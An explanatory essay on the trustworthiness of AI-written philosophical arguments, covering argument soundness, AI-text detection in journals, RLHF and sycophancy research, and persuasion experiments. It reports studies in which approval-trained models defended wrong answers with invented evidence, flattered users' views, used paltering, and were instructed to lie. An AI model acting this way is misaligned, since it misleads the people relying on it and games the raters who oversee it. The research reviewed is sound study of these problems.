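# Can philosophical arguments written by AI be trusted? Persuasion, deference and ways of testing the reasoning

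## Why philosophical arguments are hard to check

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. People ask them for philosophical arguments, such as a case against eating meat or an account of what consciousness is, and the models reply in clear, confident prose. Whether a reader has good reason to believe these replies is a question in epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief. It is also a practical problem for AI research, because researchers usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with correct ones, and philosophy has no list of correct answers.

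### What an argument is

An argument, in the philosopher's sense, consists of premises, which are the claims it starts from, and a conclusion, which is the claim the premises should support. Here is a short one that goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus:

1. Something is bad for a person only if that person experiences it.
2. Nobody experiences being dead.
3. So being dead is not bad for the person who is dead.

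The first two lines are premises and the third is the conclusion. The argument is valid, which means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion, as in this example: something is a bird only if it can fly; no penguin can fly; so no penguin is a bird. This argument has the same form as Epicurus's (every A is B, no C is B, so no C is A), but its first premise is false. Philosophers call an argument sound when it is valid and all its premises are true, and only soundness guarantees a true conclusion.

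Epicurus's argument reads much better than the one about penguins, and people have taken comfort in it for more than two thousand years. Many philosophers think it fails in the same place, at premise 1. Suppose a woman's friends betray her behind her back for years and she never finds out. Most people's first reaction is that something bad has happened to her, although she experiences none of it. If they are right, premise 1 is false and the argument is unsound, however well it is written. A defender of Epicurus can reply that the betrayal isn't bad for her, or that it only seems bad because betrayals tend to be discovered and then hurt. Checking the argument's logic took one line, but philosophers have no agreed way to settle whether these replies succeed, and so whether the premise is true.

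Arguments in real philosophical writing are even harder to check, because authors leave premises unstated or offer ones that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes one response, an AI system called Pensatura that Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It stores each argument as a set of premises plus an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, so a critic can object to that claim as well as to the premises. The prototype also uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean could confirm that Epicurus's third line follows from the first two, but it can't establish whether an undiscovered betrayal harms anyone.

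### Conceptual questions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls questions of this sort "conceptual". Roughly, a question is conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the correct answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

Philosophical arguments are hard to check partly because philosophers disagree about what counts as evidence. They disagree this way about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. One philosopher treats the feeling that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others as data that a moral theory must fit, while another treats it as a bias to get over. By contrast, mathematicians agree that a proof or a counterexample would settle the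 Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out, even though it has been open for more than 160 years. Similarly, researchers who want to find out whether a chemical causes cancer may lack the money or the decades they need, but they know what a good study would look like.

Under this definition, a question needs more than an unknowable answer to be conceptual. Nobody can find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the morning he died, but that question isn't conceptual, because no debate will bring the answer closer. The definition also leaves open whether moral questions have true answers. Someone who thinks utilitarianism is simply true or false can accept the definition, because it concerns only what people can find out.

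Cooper and colleagues conclude that philosophical arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, and they built their dataset of rated arguments on this idea. They base this on examples like the following. Alice proposes utilitarianism, and Bob is choosing between two replies. He could point to cases like the one on the bridge, where moral reactions seem to depend on more than consequences, or he could point out that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite. We can see that both replies are sensible without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. The appeal to moral reactions challenges something more central to the theory, but it always rests on intuition. The point about infinity is harder to dispute, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has restricted her theory to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues concede that a theoretical justification for their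 view is hard to give, but note that opposing camps often agree on which arguments are important. That is some evidence, though much weaker than if the camps agreed on which arguments work.

Many questions are only partly conceptual. For example, a mathematician can prove that a list of requirements for a voting system is inconsistent, but which requirements the system ought to meet is a conceptual question that the proof does not answer. A text that moves from the proof to a recommendation without marking the shift can make the recommendation look better supported than it is.

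### What a reader might be trusting

Suppose a language model writes out Epicurus's argument for a woman who is afraid of dying, and she comes away reassured. She now trusts the conclusion, but that tells us little about why, since she could have got the same belief from her grandmother. If she examined the premises and found them convincing, she trusts the argument, and it needn't bother her that a machine wrote it. But she may instead believe the conclusion because the same system was right about her taxes and her bad knee. Then she trusts the system, and her belief is a case of deference, meaning that she holds it because a source told her so, without weighing the reasons herself.

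An AI system's good record on tax questions, where mistakes eventually come to light, is weak evidence that it can be trusted on questions about death. Good reasons for trusting a source can still matter. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel grants that "a sound argument is a sound argument" but holds that readers have better reason to take a text seriously if an expert wrote it.

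A text's persuasiveness, its accuracy and the quality of its argument are also distinct. Persuasiveness is how far a text moves readers toward its conclusion, true or false. Accuracy is how close a belief or claim is to the truth. Argument quality is how well the premises are supported and how well they support the conclusion, leaving aside how the text reads. A child who is told that whales are mammals because all large sea animals are mammals may well believe it. The argument would then have persuaded the child and made the child's belief about whales more accurate, but it is a bad argument because some large sea animals, such as whale sharks, are fish. A good argument can also lead to a false conclusion. In 1870 a careful physicist had good grounds for thinking that light needs a medium to travel through, as sound does, but no such medium exists.

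In those two cases we can say who was right, because zoology and physics have supplied the answers. But suppose an experiment tested two versions of Epicurus's argument. A polished version moves the average reader's confidence in the conclusion from 20% to 60%. A clumsy version, which brings up the betrayed woman and tries to answer the objection, moves it from 20% to 25%. The experimenter can measure this difference in persuasiveness exactly. A panel of philosophers could probably agree, with some dissent, that the clumsy version contains the better argument. To work out which readers ended up closer to the truth, though, the experimenter would already have to know whether death is bad for the dead. On conceptual questions, persuasiveness is the easiest thing to measure but the least useful to a reader who wants to be right.

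### How a language model learns to argue

The way developers train language models makes the problem worse. They first split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually did. After enough repetitions the model can continue almost any kind of text, including philosophy, and Cooper and colleagues remark that the training text presumably contains both good and bad philosophy. Developers then train the model on human approval. People compare different answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers often train a second model to imitate those preferences, then adjust the language model to produce more of what scores highly. For mathematics and code,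 they can also reward answers that a program has verified. No program can verify an answer about whether death is bad, so developers have to rely more on human approval for such questions. Cooper and colleagues raise the possibility that pushing a model harder to please its users could make its judgement worse. Their best guess, which concerns the models of 2025, is also that practice on verifiable problems carries over poorly to conceptual ones.

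### How much AI text is already in philosophy

These worries already apply to published philosophy. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) estimated in November that about 12% of the philosophy published this year contains text generated or processed by a language model. His sample holds 11,954 published papers, but they span 2021 to 2026, so the figure for 2026 rests on only part of them. He took 568 texts from two respected open-access journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and 34,677 from two archives where philosophers deposit their papers, so the 12% may be a poor guide to what readers will find in leading journals.

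Noichl used an open-source detector that Li, Wan and colleagues presented in *MELD* (2026) to find the AI text. The detector responds to style. Part of its training data paired human passages with AI rewrites of them, so it couldn't use topic to tell them apart. It turns each token of a paper into a point in a 48-dimensional space, which also contains eight reference points for human writing and one for each of seven families of language model. A token's score for a family is, up to scaling, its squared distance from the nearest human point minus its squared distance from that family's point, so tokens nearer to the family's point score higher. The detector combines the family scores for each token, then scores the paper by averaging the highest-scoring quarter of its tokens, so that a few machine-written pages aren't averaged out by the human ones.

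Classifying a text as AI-written from its detector score requires a threshold. Noichl set his using papers from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each source, he chose the threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of those papers as AI text. Li and colleagues report that at a false-positive rate of 1%, their detector catches 99.7% of the AI texts in their own test set.

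We can use those two rates to calculate the true share, *p*, from the share of papers above the threshold. The detector should flag 0.997*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) of all papers. Setting that equal to 0.12 gives a *p* of about 0.11, so about one of the 12 percentage points comes from false alarms.

The AI-assisted papers that the detector misses could matter more. The 99.7% figure comes from the output of four chat models, but a philosopher who uses AI may well rework the draft. The detector gave a random AI text a higher score than a random human one only about 82% of the time on a collection of AI texts that experts had edited, compared with 50% for guessing. If it caught 70% of the AI-assisted papers in Noichl's sample, the true share of such papers would be closer to 16%.

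The false-positive rate can also differ from the intended rate. Li and colleagues found that a threshold meant to give 1% gave 5.5% on texts of at most 192 words. Noichl's papers are all at least 1,500 words long and he reset the threshold for each source, which should reduce this problem.

Noichl notes that his figure would change with the detector and the threshold, according to Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026). Pangram, a commercial detector, has a reported false-positive rate of one in 10,000, a hundred times stricter than his setting, but would have cost around five dollars a paper. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports the results of a team that ran Pangram on the abstracts of US philosophy dissertations. The team found AI writing in 1.3% of abstracts in 2024, 7.8% in 2025 and 11.1% so far in 2026, with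 about a quarter of this year's expected dissertations analysed. The match with Noichl's 12% is partly luck, since the team counted any abstract with more than 2% AI text.

Estimates of AI use can vary greatly depending on what is counted. In Julian Nyarko's analysis of 165 law review articles from this year (Leiter Reports, 2026), 15.2% showed some AI signal, but only 5.5% had more than 5% AI-written words, and AI wrote an estimated 1.1% of all the words. Noichl counts AI use in any form, so a paper whose author worked out every step and then had a model polish the English counts the same as a paper that a model wrote from start to finish. The 12% is therefore a much better measure of how often machine prose reaches readers of philosophy than of how often a machine came up with the argument.

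Editors have begun to react anyway. Since 15 June 2026, PhilSci-Archive, one of the two archives Noichl searched, has restricted who may submit, after what it calls "a sharp increase in junk submissions". Daily Nous reported that the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article largely written by an AI and decided within the same month to prohibit AI-authored content. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, or BJPS (2026), adopted a deliberately cautious policy in October on the ground that philosophy has no consensus on the proper use of AI. Journals have referees to check arguments, but Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that AI has written some of the referee reports too. Other readers will have less help. Clay wants Pensatura to offer "philosophy on demand", fast enough to inform consequential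 decisions, and people with a decision due within days are unlikely to spend that time checking a single premise.

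## How training on human approval can reward persuasion over correctness

Developers who want to train a language model to write better philosophy have to rely largely on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that RLHF makes language models more persuasive.

### Where correctness drops out

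A language model might write several hundred short essays on whether death is bad for the person who dies, and philosophers or paid members of the public would score them. People read too slowly to score all the text that training needs, so a second model, called the reward model, learns from their scores and scores the rest. Training then makes the language model more likely to write essays like the high-scoring ones.

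Correctness affects this training only through the rater's judgment. A rater who knows when Epicurus lived will mark down an essay that puts him in the nineteenth century, and the model will make fewer mistakes like it. But she can't look up whether an undiscovered betrayal harms anyone, so if an essay gets that wrong, she still scores it on how convincing she finds it. That depends partly on real merits, such as a reply to the obvious objection, and partly on features such as a confident tone. The reward model learns only from her score, so it rewards both.

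A simple model gives an idea of the size of the problem. Let an argument's score be *r* = *q* + *s*, where *q* is the quality of the argument and *s* is its stylistic appeal. Suppose *q* and *s* are independent and each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero, so that zero is average. Someone who knows only the score should then expect the quality to be

E[*q* | *r*] = *r* × var(*q*) / (var(*q*) + var(*s*)),

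where var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Take an argument that scores 2. If quality and style vary equally, its expected quality is 2 × 1/2 = 1. If the variance of style is three times as large, its expected quality is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, and style accounts for the other 1.5. Quality that a rater fails to notice can't raise the score, so questions that are hard to check belong nearer the second case.

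Even there, a higher score means a better argument on average. So as long as quality and style are independent, selecting for approval improves the reasoning, only more slowly than the style. The reasoning can get worse only if quality and style are negatively correlated, as they were in the two versions of Epicurus's argument. The clumsy version was better because it brought up the betrayed woman, but bringing her up also meant that it persuaded fewer people. If *c* is the covariance of *q* and *s*, which is negative when good arguments tend to have less appeal, the fraction becomes (var(*q*) + *c*) / (var(*q*) + var(*s*) + 2*c*). With variances of 1 and 3 and *c* = −1.2, that is −0.2/1.6, and an argument that scores 2 has an expected quality of −0.25, which is below average. These numbers imply a correlation of about −0.7, which is probably stronger than any in real philosophical writing,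 where muddled prose and muddled thought often go together.

The model has no term for accuracy, so a high-quality argument for a false conclusion counts as a success. It also has no term for whether the rater likes the conclusion, and it treats raters as one person with fixed tastes. It describes a fixed pool of arguments, but training changes the pool. A language model can add a confident tone to every essay it writes, but it can't come up with a new counterexample every time, so style may improve faster than the formula suggests.

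### An experiment on real readers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The team trained small models of about seven billion parameters. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

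The team then hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, to judge the answers about passages. They had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. The team also hired ten students who knew Python to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after approval training.

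| Training setup | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, rewarded by Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

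Training barely improved the models' correctness in any of the three setups, but it changed how they defended their mistakes. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending another, which raters caught easily. After training, it defended one answer throughout, made subtler logical errors, and invented more believable evidence. One answer about academic publishing included invented quotations full of precise economic figures, and a rater approved it because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". When the team rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved, and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

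Other researchers have often cited this result as a demonstration that approval training produces sophists. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had hardly given the models a chance to be right. The software cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model scored each argument using only the question and the two answers, without any of the passage.

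Chandna and colleagues reran the setup that used Chatbot Arena preferences with a newer model, the full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 72%. When they removed the restored text, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell during training as it had in their replication of the original run. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they examined the programming task only briefly. Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that other developers' software often cuts text short too, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage to imitate raters with no time to check a long source.

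The 2024 result is now weak evidence about how companies ordinarily train their models, but it may tell us more about philosophy than the repaired version does. In the original run, the reward model didn't have the passage and could score an argument only on whether it sounded right, so approval led the model toward arguments that sounded right. Approval led the model toward the truth in the repaired run, where the reward model could compare arguments with the passage. Developers can't make the same repair for a question such as whether death is bad for the dead, because there is no passage to supply. Raters can still check whether the premises support the conclusion and look for counterexamples, so philosophy probably falls somewhere between the two runs, though neither experiment shows where.

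### Agreement as a way to earn approval

Raters may also reward an argument for reaching a conclusion they already hold. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse the user's opinion even when it is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the main findings. Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing two answers were more likely to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had become excessively flattering. The finding closest to philosophy comes from a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose account they were given.

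None of this means that approval training always makes a model more agreeable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. For any trait of an answer, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, they proved that a small amount of training changes the trait's frequency by roughly

β × Cov(trait, reward),

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones, and less common if they earn less. The same rule covers quality in the simple model above, where the covariance between quality and score is var(*q*) + *c*. Approval training starts to damage the reasoning exactly when that sum turns negative.

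Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, in words such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored agreement higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more answers, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest, so on most questions selecting for reward made the model more likely to correct the user. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, also concludes that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the bias in the raters' comparisons, and adds that studies disagree about whether larger models are more sycophantic.

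Those were factual questions, on which a rater or reward model has some chance of knowing that the user is wrong. There are two reasons to expect more drift toward agreement in philosophy. First, raters and reward models have less knowledge of the right answer, so a preference for agreement has more influence on the score. Second, the effect scales with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model agrees with the user before training. The effect is therefore largest for a model that argues for and against Epicurus equally often, and very small for one that nearly always gives the same answer, as it might about the capital of France.

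Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty to subtract from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from rising. Applying it requires developers to know which beliefs are false, and on conceptual questions nobody does. Penalising all agreement would only train the model to disagree with users even when they are right. Developers can still vary the user's stated position, as *EvalSafetyGap* recommends. If a model calls Epicurus's argument about death decisive when the user likes it and hopeless when the user doesn't, it is wrongly following the user's opinion, whether or not the argument is sound. This test would not detect a bad argument that the model gives to every user.

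A model can also win approval without agreeing with anyone. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after approval training and found that the share of answers with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). A philosophical equivalent might be writing "many philosophers now accept" instead of giving a reason.

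Much depends on whose approval the developer collects. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers, who complained that the models of the time were too neutral and too servile to be much use in their work. Raters with those tastes might well reward a model for disagreeing with them. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias toward agreement is worst when users rate the answers to their own questions, because the rater is then sure to share the user's mistakes. They haven't tested this, but a developer could easily have philosophers rate answers to other people's questions.

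### When the AI means well

Michael Dickens, a writer who favours pausing development of the most advanced AI, argued in 2026 that approval training could do great harm even if the AI sincerely wanted to help. In his view, a good future depends on solving hard problems in ethics, and people have no straightforward way to judge whether a proposed solution is correct. If developers improve an AI's philosophy by having professional philosophers grade it, they train it to produce what those philosophers find persuasive. A very capable system could then come up with badly mistaken moral principles and convince humanity to adopt them permanently. It wouldn't need to deceive anyone, because it might believe the principles too.

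That makes the argument hard to answer with the usual safeguards, which mostly check whether an AI is lying or hiding something. Its weakest step is the claim that training on approval leads to error. Arguments that persuade philosophers are hopefully better than average, and in the simple model the reasoning improves along with the style unless the two are strongly opposed. Dickens can accept this, because he needs only that persuasiveness grows faster than reliability, so that people come to trust the AI's ethics more than they should, and that they act on it in ways they can't reverse. The evidence above makes the first condition plausible. The second depends on how people use the advice, and a society that kept arguing and could reverse its decisions would be much less at risk from a persuasive mistake.

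Dickens sketches a different way of training, which reverses the reward when the answer is provably wrong. Suppose a model argues for a false mathematical claim and a rater accepts it. Ordinary approval training would reinforce that argument, but Dickens would penalise it, and more heavily the more the rater liked it. He hopes the model would become good at arguing for truths and bad at arguing for falsehoods, and stay that way on questions where nobody can prove the answer.

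Dickens doubts the plan would work and can't say whether it would reduce the risk or increase it. He thinks rewards and penalties are probably not enough to keep AI systems from acting against people's interests in general, and he sees no reason why this case should be easier. The model might only pretend to be unpersuasive. A more basic problem is that a model could learn "never argue convincingly for something a checker can refute", which would avoid every penalty in training but still let it argue for anything in ethics. In Wen's experiment, rewarding correctness made the wrong outputs less misleading, but the team trained and tested the model on the same kind of task, so the result is weak evidence about whether the habit would carry over to ethics.

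### Will philosophy lag behind mathematics and coding?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has warned for years that AI may become much better at other subjects than at philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, from early 2024, he compared the problem to image generators' trouble with human hands, which then often came out with four or six fingers. The training data contained few clear pictures of hands, and hands take many shapes. But anyone can spot a bad hand, photographers can easily take more pictures, and engineers know what a hand looks like. Dai argued that philosophy has the same shortage of good examples but none of these remedies. Nobody can quickly produce more first-rate philosophy, people struggle to recognise it, and no one can write down the principles that make it good. Dai has since argued more generally that AI training needs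 either huge amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback, and that philosophy offers neither.

Image generators did get much better at hands, as Dai later acknowledged, but his argument implies that philosophy will be harder to improve. One reader asked him whether good examples of philosophy exist but are hard to find, or whether people disagree too much about what counts as good for anyone to collect them. Dai said he was unsure. The answer affects how much more spending would help. If Cooper and colleagues are right that people can judge arguments more easily than conclusions, developers can get better data by paying careful philosophers for their time, and philosophy's lag becomes largely a matter of money. If philosophers' ratings mostly reflect their own schools of thought, paying for more ratings won't resolve the disagreement.

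The lag may also vary within philosophy. Wittgenstein thought that philosophers should clarify language rather than build theories. If he was right, the lag may be smaller, because language models get plenty of practice at clarifying text and companies have strong reason to improve them at it. Dai's worry applies better to questions such as what people owe to future generations, where unclear language is seldom the main obstacle.

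Another reader asked Dai why philosophical ability wouldn't develop along with an AI's other abilities. *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes the fullest case that it might. Evolution selected people for surviving and having children, which favoured a general ability to reason. That ability turned out to work on philosophy too, although evolution never selected for correct views about questions such as the nature of time. If an AI needs the same general ability to do well at mathematics and science, it may become good at philosophy without anyone training it to. Developers can also aim at philosophical skill directly, which evolution never did. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't treat this as certain, and also discusses fallbacks such as having each generation of AI evaluate the next, or Carl Shulman's idea of trusting whichever ways of reasoning do best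 on checkable questions.

The analogy assumes that humans are good at philosophy. In an August 2026 piece on Leiter Reports, Kaufman observed that every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia, and he doesn't expect this to produce agreed truths. Bentham's Bulldog replies in effect that some things are known. For example, hardly anyone still defends logical positivism, the view that a statement means something only if it is true by definition or observation could confirm it. Both observations fit the idea that people are fairly good at finding out that a theory fails, but much worse at finding out which theory is true. An AI that inherited the same abilities would be a useful critic, but its favourite moral theory might deserve no more trust than a human philosopher's.

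Evolution may have given people false starting points as well as the ability to reason. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them. Most people believe, for example, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers' children, and evolution would have produced that belief whether or not it was correct. A model trained on human writing will learn it too. Better reasoning may not remove it, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reflection may only make a person's beliefs consistent with one another. Someone who accepts Epicurus's first premise and concludes that undiscovered betrayals are harmless has consistent beliefs that may still be false.

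Approval training also differs from evolution in that it directly rewards philosophical writing, according to how readers react. So the analogy works best for abilities that a model learns elsewhere, say from mathematics with a proof checker, and then applies to philosophy. Cooper and colleagues guessed that such skills carried over poorly in the models of 2025. Scoring a model's philosophy might make it better at philosophy than those skills alone would, or it might teach the model to please its scorers.

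The same difficulty affects the most optimistic reading of recent progress. In *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether goodness is a natural category that an AI could discover, the researcher Davidad says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models seem to have grasped what it means to be good, rather than just mirroring human values. He takes this as support for his long-held belief that a mind superhuman in every other field would also be superhuman at morality. But companies also trained those models to give answers that people approve of, so a model that had only learned to sound good to thoughtful people would have given him much the same impression as one that understood goodness.

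AI seems likely to lag in philosophy, because a developer can check a million mathematical answers overnight but can't do the same for a single moral theory. The size of the lag is much less clear, and whether it is inevitable was still one of the main questions when Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed Dai in June 2026. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates in philosophy and somewhat below doctoral students, but this ranking is less reliable because it rests on a reader's impression of how good the answers are. In comments on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai says he expects that AIs will by default also lack the ability to notice this weakness and see why it matters, though he thinks that may be easier to fix than the philosophy itself. The AIs would also have to admit the weakness to raters, who may prefer a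 confident answer.

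## When AI arguments change minds without making them more accurate

Training on human approval can make a model's arguments more convincing than is justified, but this harms readers only if the arguments change their minds. Many of the large experiments on how people respond to AI persuasion use non-philosophical questions, because those have answers that researchers can check.

### Why researchers use questions with known answers

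Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone sitting in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it into the pool. It goes down. The rock pushes aside its own weight in water when it is in the canoe, but only its own volume when it is on the bottom of the pool, which is less water because rock is denser. Only 19% of the students who tried out the question got it right.

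Suppose a student is 70% sure that the water goes up, and a conversation with an AI system leaves her 80% sure that it goes down, which is correct. Her confidence in the correct answer has risen from 30% to 80%, making her 50 points more accurate. If the system had instead made her 95% sure that the water goes up, she would be 25 points less accurate. Nobody could do this calculation for the readers persuaded by the polished version of Epicurus's argument.

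Results from questions with an answer key apply to philosophy only if people respond to a puzzle about death roughly as they do to a puzzle about a canoe.

### Advisers that are always wrong

Jones and colleagues had students answer 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rate their confidence. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again. The researchers told GPT-4.5 which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

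On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback), and others never did. The table gives the share of students who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

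| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student was confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student was confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two cover 203 students who had conversations in a third experiment, where the team randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. In that experiment, the always-wrong adviser did better than the always-right one when students got no feedback, by 48% to 38%, but the difference is not statistically significant. In the two no-feedback rows, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the adviser's influence.

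The 67% is only partly reassuring, because the adviser in the third experiment argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question whatever its record. Two thirds of the students who had seen it get four questions right therefore let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been confident about. Feedback protected students from an adviser with a bad record, but it didn't help them notice when an adviser with a good record made its first mistake. The woman who believes an AI about death because it was right about her taxes is in a similar position, except that she will never find out whether it was wrong about death.

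Students who were unsure and got feedback became much more confident after the conversation but, on average, no more accurate. Their average confidence in their answer to the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The design explains much of the lack of improvement in accuracy, since the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. An assistant that was usually right would have raised accuracy.

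In the second experiment, where nobody saw the answers, students rated the always-right adviser as making fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one, but they followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Even students who saw the answers couldn't tell whether a bad adviser was making honest errors or following instructions to mislead them.

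### People against machines

In a fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants. This time the team recruited American adults online, used the newer GPT-5, and gave everyone feedback. People ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of conversations with a human. Those figures include conversations where the two agreed from the start. When an adviser disagreed in the first conversation, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 50%.

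A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, against 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to tell apart. This is probably because the human advisers argued for randomly assigned positions, often without understanding them. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One defended a true claim by saying that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Advisers who gave the right answer but explained it badly probably gained little credibility.

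This is a comparison with amateurs who had no particular reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid their human persuaders whenever the other person chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Of 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz of ten two-option questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, working alone, with a human persuader or with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

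When Claude argued for an answer, people gave that answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human was arguing. Claude's lead was about 3 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10 points when it argued for the wrong one.

| Quiz takers' accuracy | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
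| With a paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% |

The two columns average 68.8% for Claude and 70.2% for the humans. A persuader that was right half the time therefore changed many answers but left people about as accurate as if they had worked alone.

How often would it have to be right to do some good? If it argues for the right answer on a share *t* of the questions, Claude changes accuracy by

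12.2*t* − 15.1(1 − *t*)

points, which is positive only when *t* is above about 55%. In a follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3, the gain was 8.3 points and the loss 17.5, so the threshold there is about 68%. The calculation assumes that the two effects would stay the same size if *t* changed, and they might not, because people would presumably come to trust a more reliable adviser more. The threshold also depends on the audience, since people who already know most of the answers have more to lose. Still, a current model that chose its own side would easily pass 55% on trivia. For moral philosophy we don't know *t*, and we have no answer key with which to estimate it.

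### Does the truth have an advantage?

Researchers call it a truth advantage when people are easier to persuade of true claims than of false ones. A large truth advantage would make AI persuasion much less worrying, because AI arguments for false claims would tend to fail.

People who took the quiz alone got 29.8% of answers wrong, and a truthful Claude corrected the equivalent of 41% of those. A deceptive Claude made the equivalent of 22% of the otherwise correct answers wrong. Moving someone toward the truth was therefore about twice as easy as moving them away from it, but false arguments still had a larger total effect because there were more correct answers to change.

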